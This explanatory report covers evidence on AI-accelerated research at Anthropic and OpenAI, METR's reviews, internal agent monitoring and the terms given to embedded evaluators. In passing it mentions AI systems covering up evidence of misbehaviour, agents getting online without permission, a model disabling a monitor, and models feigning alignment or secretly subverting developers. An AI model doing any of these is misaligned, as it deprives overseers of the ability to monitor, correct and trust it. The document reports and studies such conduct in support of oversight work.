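A similar argument broke out in biology that month. On 23 September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Laboratory tests can show what an enzyme does, but not how much of the discovery Claude made and how much it learned from its users. That would require comparing the group's unpublished results with what the group told Claude and what Claude produced afterwards. Bloom could correct OpenAI's claim in October 2025 because the earlier solutions were in print. When the earlier work is unpublished, an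 outside specialist has to rely on records held by the researchers and the company, who disagree.

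## Automated AI research, judged from inside the companies

The researchers in Copenhagen could compare Anthropic's records with their own, but when a model helps to build its successor, the company building it holds almost all the evidence. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see how much of the next model's code it wrote, how long a person would have needed for the same work, or how good the unreleased models are. This matters because faster research produces better models, which can speed up the research again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that extreme and risky abilities could then appear suddenly.

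### Replacing researchers or speeding them up

Developers base their thresholds for AI research on whether a model could do a researcher's job or on how much faster research has become. In early 2026 Anthropic asked whether Claude could stand in for an entry-level researcher, a grade it calls L4. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses both approaches. A model reaches Critical, the highest level, if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

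AI could make a company's research massively faster without replacing its researchers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the example of a company where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people decide what to study. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

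Neither approach is easy to apply. Staff can only give their opinions on whether a model could do a junior colleague's job. A company that measures the pace of progress has to build several models at the new pace before it can detect an acceleration, which by then is months old. METR recommended that Anthropic also report earlier signs, such as changes in the efficiency of its training methods and its spending on research.

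### Asking the staff

By November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, all its tests of AI research were close to saturation, so it asked employees who used the model heavily to estimate how much it increased their output. The model's system card reported that the median estimate was a doubling and the mean was more than a tripling, so a few people evidently gave very high estimates.

A survey of 16 employees became the main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had not crossed a threshold. The survey's most important question, as METR describes it, was whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

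Five of the 16 chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 participants thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold and one answer was missing.

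METR objected more strongly to the answer options. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was zero, so even 16 identical answers could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the level of safeguards above the one Anthropic had adopted in 2025, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought that both could nudge staff towards ruling the threshold out, and that a private conversation could put more pressure on them than a form. It saw only summaries of the follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure. Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, so the follow-ups would not have caught it if any of the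 other 11 employees had misread the question in the opposite direction.

METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the Risk Report. Other evidence led it to agree that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do automated AI research, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field. Outsiders have no such evidence about a model that the company does not share.

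METR also took about two months to complete the review, starting on 6 March and publishing on 8 May. A month before publication, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

Later surveys asked more people, but most asked about personal productivity rather than whether a model could replace a colleague. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Mythos Preview, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times their usual output with it, according to gentic.news. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, staff put the figure for the best internal model at about 12 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this was double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers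 for its first Frontier Risk Report, and they said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | Their output | median 2 times, mean over 3 times | Claude Opus 4.5 system card |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | The value of their work | 1.6 to 2.1 times on average | Backlist |
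| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Their output with Claude Mythos Preview | median about 4 times | gentic.news |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic staff, on Slack | Their productivity with Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times on average | The Indian Express |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, on Slack | Their productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times on average | The Indian Express |

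The lowest figures come from the only question about value. A question about output tends to get higher answers, because someone who uses a model to write scripts nobody needs has produced more without adding much value. The 349 workers also had older tools than the staff who answered in October.

People can badly misjudge how AI affects their own speed. METR tested this in early 2025 with an uplift study, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced software developers did 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI increased their working time by 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting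 cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as usual but were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They used models from early 2025, so the study doesn't show how much current models help. But a better model doesn't necessarily make its users better at judging their own speed. Correcting for an error of the same size would reduce the 1.6 to 2.1 in METR's survey to between 1.1 and 1.4, but would reduce the 12 from the Slack polls only to eight.

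However, even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Employees spend part of their time waiting for training runs, and somebody has to review what the models write. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company calls an example of Amdahl's law. According to this law, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

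1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company's work overall would go about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the overall work would go only 2.2 times as fast. So the employees could be right about their own work even if the company only doubled its pace.

Counting code has the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

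### An index with Claude as the rater

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's AI research work by how much of it AI does and doesn't depend on how productive people feel. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI had at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

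Anthropic used Claude to rate how much Claude had done, and acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work. If the rater wrongly gave AL4 to 10% of the tasks that don't qualify and missed 10% of those that do, the measured share would be 26% when the true share was 20%.

February's low figure limits how common this kind of error could have been that month. A rater that wrongly gave AL4 to 10% of tasks would have reported about 10% in February even if the true share was zero. If Anthropic used the same rater and instructions for both months, a constant tendency to exaggerate can't explain most of the rise. But the errors may have become more common. By August, Claude may have been close to earning AL4 on far more tasks, and a generous rater would have moved many of those up. Outsiders would need to see the tasks to find out.

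We also can't tell from a high reading how much faster the research goes. When Claude leads a quarter of the work, the company gains little time if that quarter consists of routine jobs that never held anyone up, but may gain a lot if it includes experiments everyone was waiting for.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI defines this as a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do. The system works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities.

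The agents' success rates on real research tasks are modest for such a claim. In October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successes on tasks of that length had needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, the agents completed fewer than 18% of these tasks without help.

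The claim could still be true, because people also help human interns and the definition sets no minimum success rate. But the definition leaves OpenAI to decide which tasks count as well-defined and how much direction is too much. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is also making strong progress towards a more ambitious goal, an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend).

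### Two rejected results, and a dispute about public data

Outsiders can test whether a model does good research by giving it a problem that somebody has solved but not yet published. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

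The original authors were unusually well placed to judge because they had spent months on the same questions. They may also have been hard to please, since they had already settled on their own answers. Two rejections out of two are still consistent with a true success rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. The more informative finding is that the agents managed the engineering and still failed, which suggests that they were weaker at deciding what to do and interpreting the results.

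Anthropic sees a similar division of labour. According to gentic.news, the company regards research taste and judgment as people's remaining advantage, meaning the ability to choose problems that matter and recognise a dead end. It has evidence that this advantage is shrinking. When it compared models' choices of the next step in a research session with people's, Claude Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These figures don't contradict Kirgis and colleagues, because choosing one good step is easier than planning a whole paper.

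Ramez Naam doubts that any great acceleration is under way. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's figures for real research tasks as flat. Over the longer period from March to October, OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled, which is hard to call flat, though Naam could be right about part of that period. A higher success rate also doesn't establish that the company's research has sped up, which would require comparing the pace of progress before and after.

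Whether AI progress appears to have sped up may depend on who can see the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those scores became public only in November, when METR published its findings from 11 weeks at Anthropic.

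### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR has published the fullest outside check on these claims so far. Its researchers studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and staff numbers, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one useful item was the date each model became available to most employees. These dates put the models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, so Anthropic supplied their scores.

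The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The result depends considerably on which models METR includes and how it fits the data. The table draws on thezvi, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

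| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times | thezvi |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Infobae |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Lorica |
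| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 | Infobae |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that changing the assumption about the benchmark tasks' difficulty moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The drop to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models is consistent with this. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and thought the index sometimes understated how much models had improved at real work.

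METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have sped up by about 20% without it. In interviews, Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

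METR's figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's earlier statements because they use different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in its August Risk Report, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and Anthropic's staff were already using AI in 2024 and 2025, so AI's total contribution could be larger than METR's acceleration figure suggests.

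Readers of the August report also got a firmer answer than METR did. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that Anthropic might plausibly exceed a factor of two overall. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document, notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

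Whether two counts as dramatic acceleration depends on how one reads Anthropic's policy. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, read the policy alongside her METR colleagues' report and wrote that the threshold appeared to her to have "already been crossed", thezvi reports. Anthropic had not said so. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised an analysis that would cover where the company stood against its policy (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

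Other experts can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Helping them go faster is a serious concern if acceleration is itself the danger. But METR says readers have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. METR's team was not unanimous, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

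METR had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The report has since raised concern among researchers about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

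### Whether models can do the evaluators' work

If AI can speed up research, it might also speed up evaluation. Anthropic already uses software to monitor its agents. In August, about 30,000 of them worked at the same time on its most-used internal platform, and Business Today reports that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. At one second per decision, a person would need about 140 working years to review them all. An automated monitor blocked about 21,000 decisions, or roughly one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged one or two records per thousand. About 50 urgent cases a week reached human reviewers.

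This saves an enormous amount of human time, but the reviewers mostly see what the software has flagged. To learn how much it misses, they would also have to read records chosen at random. If one unflagged record in 100,000 contained something serious, they would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. It takes less work to plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches, as METR's staff do when they attack these systems, but this only tests for violations that somebody has thought of. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which would make the remaining cases harder to find.

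Models have been most useful as evaluators when a person could easily check what they found, as with the errors they flagged in FrontierMath. They were harder to check when they summarised records too long for anyone to read, as in the Hugging Face investigation. Models also seem poor at inventing new tests, since METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful in November.

Claude's ratings in the automation index fall somewhere between these cases. Each rating takes a knowledgeable person some time to check, but checking about 300 randomly chosen tasks would be enough to estimate the share at AL4 to within five percentage points. At half an hour per task, this would take one person about four weeks. A model from another developer could rate the same tasks as a further check, and Anthropic could run an open-weight model on its own computers to avoid sending its records to a competitor.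 Even a small evaluator could spare someone for four weeks, but that person would need access to the records of Anthropic's internal research.

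## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to many of its internal systems. They are embedded evaluators, meaning they work for an outside organisation but do their testing inside the developer. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. The two companies had promised these arrangements on the same day in September, but the terms they signed are quite different.

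### From the promise to the contracts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his promise on 12 September in an essay that urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow. According to Boise State Public Radio, he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. METR and Redwood Research had published their findings on the Hugging Face breach about two weeks earlier.

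Both companies also said evaluators should be free to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted them to release key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI backed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would be a serious restriction in such a small field.

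One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

The companies had a real problem, because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A method that makes training much cheaper is valuable to a competitor, but an evaluator can also use it to judge how soon a more capable model might arrive. However, a developer that controls publication can also change parts of a report that contain no secrets. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face breach and removed non-public data, though the researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. More than 200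 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

On 14 October METR proposed its own conditions. According to Reuters, it said developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators should be able to tell readers about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

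### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It says evaluators need expertise for this, including the ability to notice when a test has gone wrong because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. They should also hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the other two conditions: access to information about how the company trained and safeguarded its models, and freedom to publish.

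Only METR has terms that come close to meeting all of these conditions. Anthropic has divided its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. The third tier adds access like an employee's, and METR is the only organisation in it.

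SecureBio, which published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. It is in the first tier, so Anthropic can block its review, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "without editorial control". Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves this right with new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides get used to each other. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will evaluate and attack models and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic called Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September but has not said which tier it belongs to. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

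METR's new access lets it look for evidence itself. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the non-public evidence was existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. An evaluator who can search internal systems is harder to mislead, because the company would also have to hide a document from its own risk staff.

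### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. METR and Redwood Research had already run a pilot exercise at the company to test its monitoring of AI agents. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new remits from the announcements.

Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. METR and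 OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour after the main part of its training. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

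None of the four has the job of finding new capabilities in OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Some of this work will still reveal capabilities, since planning sabotage without any trace of it in written reasoning is itself a capability. But an unexpected ability in virology or mathematics could easily fall outside all four remits. METR's work at Anthropic is broader because it covers the company's risk assessments, which have to begin with what the models can do.

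METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The table includes more of the limits on Apollo's access, from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | six | six | not found |
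| Duration | not found | four months | not found |
| Open to them | internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | code, data, training records and unfinished models relevant to subversion | METR: models and records from one training run; Goodfire: models' internals; Transluce: alignment tests |
| Closed to them | customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; internal Slack | internal Slack; other limits not found |
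| Contact with staff | staff may share information as they would with a colleague | staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | limited; details not found |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | two reports, with Apollo's own conclusions | findings to follow; Goodfire's are mainly for OpenAI |
| Redactions | narrow categories set in advance; METR can criticise them publicly | confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | confidential information |
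| Payment | none, under METR's policy | not found | METR: none, under its policy; others not found |
| Sources | Reuters, Infobae | Mowshowitz, UA.News, Boise State Public Radio | Mowshowitz, ITPro, Boise State Public Radio |

Several of OpenAI's limits are much tighter than "employee-like access" suggests. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a model disabled a monitor in the spring. Apollo could search the records for the event, but if the agreement doesn't cover records from that period, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions,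 but not what the engineer had said.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. An evaluator with access might have learned of the agents' message board in June, as the on-call staff did, without knowing whom to ask.

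Apollo agrees that its access falls short. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, it thinks a truly independent evaluation requires the same access as an employee, including all relevant data, logs and documents, even those the developer would like to hide. For example, John Steidley of Palisade Research says that if a model allows people to shut it down in a test, an evaluator needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained it to do well on that kind of test. Apollo nevertheless values its right to describe the limits publicly, and calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

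OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for the claims under study. That may be right, but it depends on knowing in advance which claims matter. METR will see a single training run. Under the same agreement in the spring, METR would have seen the agents that got online without permission in May only if OpenAI had selected that run.

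Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI has voluntarily let credible organisations in, but should also say clearly that it has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that developers signed in September. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but worries that OpenAI cites the Accord because it commits developers to less than Altman called for.

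### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's commitment was in doubt before it signed any of the contracts. Around the start of October it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, says an investigation found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. OpenAI did not publish its evidence. It denied that it had dismissed them, or anyone else, for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety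 Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than this.

The researchers believe that OpenAI used this as a pretext. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thinks he was really dismissed for spending months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

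Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. The three wrote in an open letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that colleagues would conclude they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups.

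Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the same information again, and the researchers may not know everything the company holds against them. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but OpenAI signed with METR about five weeks after its statement.

The dismissals could harm evaluators less visibly, because an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't judge what is safe to tell METR and may decide to say nothing. This would happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Employees on the approved list at least know that they may talk to Apollo, though the list also lets OpenAI choose whom Apollo hears from. Anthropic's rule gives its staff more confidence, because it lets them share everything outside a few named categories.

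### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to find risks before they affect the public. The comparison fits because an evaluator who spends months inside an organisation learns which reports to read and which employees will answer candidly, and can ask about a problem while there is still time to fix it. An evaluator who has only four days with an unfamiliar model before release can do very little of this.

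Bank examiners have much more power than METR, however. They have a legal right to examine a bank, and the bank cannot choose them or send them away. Their agency can order the bank to change its practices and penalize it if it refuses. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and it can only publish its opinion.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to the comparison for a different reason. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get teams of examiners who rotate in and out, with procedures developed over decades. METR has six people and very little precedent. Rotation matters because examiners who stay at one bank for years may come to see its problems as its managers do. METR would find it hard to rotate people because six employees are already 12% to 17% of its staff.

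The embedded evaluators are freer to publish than bank examiners, who normally keep their findings confidential because news of a weak bank could cause a run on it. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, which is its main source of influence because it can't give orders.

Even supervisors with legal powers may not get problems fixed in time. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly. METR could have the same trouble, with less power to overcome it. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards are too weak would help only if Anthropic, its customers or a government acted on it.

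### Six people in a company of thousands

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell says. He welcomes METR's access but expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. In his experience, two security auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, but their work gives no assurance about the rest. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

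METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research gives an idea of how much six people could do. Four METR researchers worked on it part-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. A full-time team of six could do that much work in under five weeks, so it could investigate about ten questions of this size in a year of 46 working weeks if it did nothing else.

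Ten thorough investigations a year would be far more outside scrutiny than Anthropic has had before. They would still leave most of the company's work unexamined, and the answer to the November assessment's one question was a range from 1.3 to 3. Apollo's team at OpenAI has a narrower task. If all six members work full-time for four months, they will have about 104 person-weeks for two reports, nearly twice as much time per report as METR had.

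Whether a small team is enough also depends on how common a problem is. If one in 20 internal safety reviews had a serious flaw, evaluators who picked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed review. Six people can read 60 reviews, but they would be much less likely to find a problem that occurred only once, such as a single alert that staff misread in June. To find it, they would need a tip from an employee, or software that searches the records. In August, Anthropic's most-used internal platform ran about 5,000 agents at a time for each of the six evaluators who arrived in October.

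To select reviews at random, evaluators must also be able to see the full list. The METR team at Anthropic may be able to, since its access is similar to that of the company's own risk staff. Apollo gets only material related to agreed claims and may have to accept OpenAI's view of what is relevant. Sixty evaluators under Apollo's restriction could miss something that six with free access would find.

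More people would also help because the six cannot all be experts in virology, hacking and machine learning. Anthropic partly makes up for this by asking SecureBio to look at biology, though it gives SecureBio worse terms. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's results, which is difficult when the evidence never leaves the company.

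METR could not supply many more people by itself. Placing six at each of the four developers covered in its first Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, about half of its staff by the highest estimate of its size and more than two-thirds by a lower one.

### How independent METR is

METR's critics think it is too close to the companies. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* points out that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Beth Barnes herself worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of METR's main funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has long supported research on AI risk. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. SE Gyges put the question in the title of an essay,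 *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

METR replies that it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. This addresses the simplest kind of influence, but not friendship, shared assumptions or the hope of a later job at one of these companies. A former Anthropic employee may trust an ex-colleague's explanation that a stranger would question, but may also know that a reassuring number comes from a badly designed survey. An evaluator with no ties to the industry would avoid that bias but would probably need a long time to learn what to look for.

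METR's published work is better evidence of its independence from Anthropic than its staff's careers are. In May it showed that Anthropic had misreported the result of its own staff survey. METR disagreed with the company again on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that wanted above all to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have written this. However, readers can see only the disagreements METR chose to publish, so they can't know whether it was too generous elsewhere.

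METR also risks losing its access. Experts told Reuters that letting Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers is a problem. Neither company has announced anything that would stop it from ending an arrangement or letting one expire. METR lists three past evaluations that involved no company, and all three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, METR could still test Claude as a customer but would lose access to the internal records.

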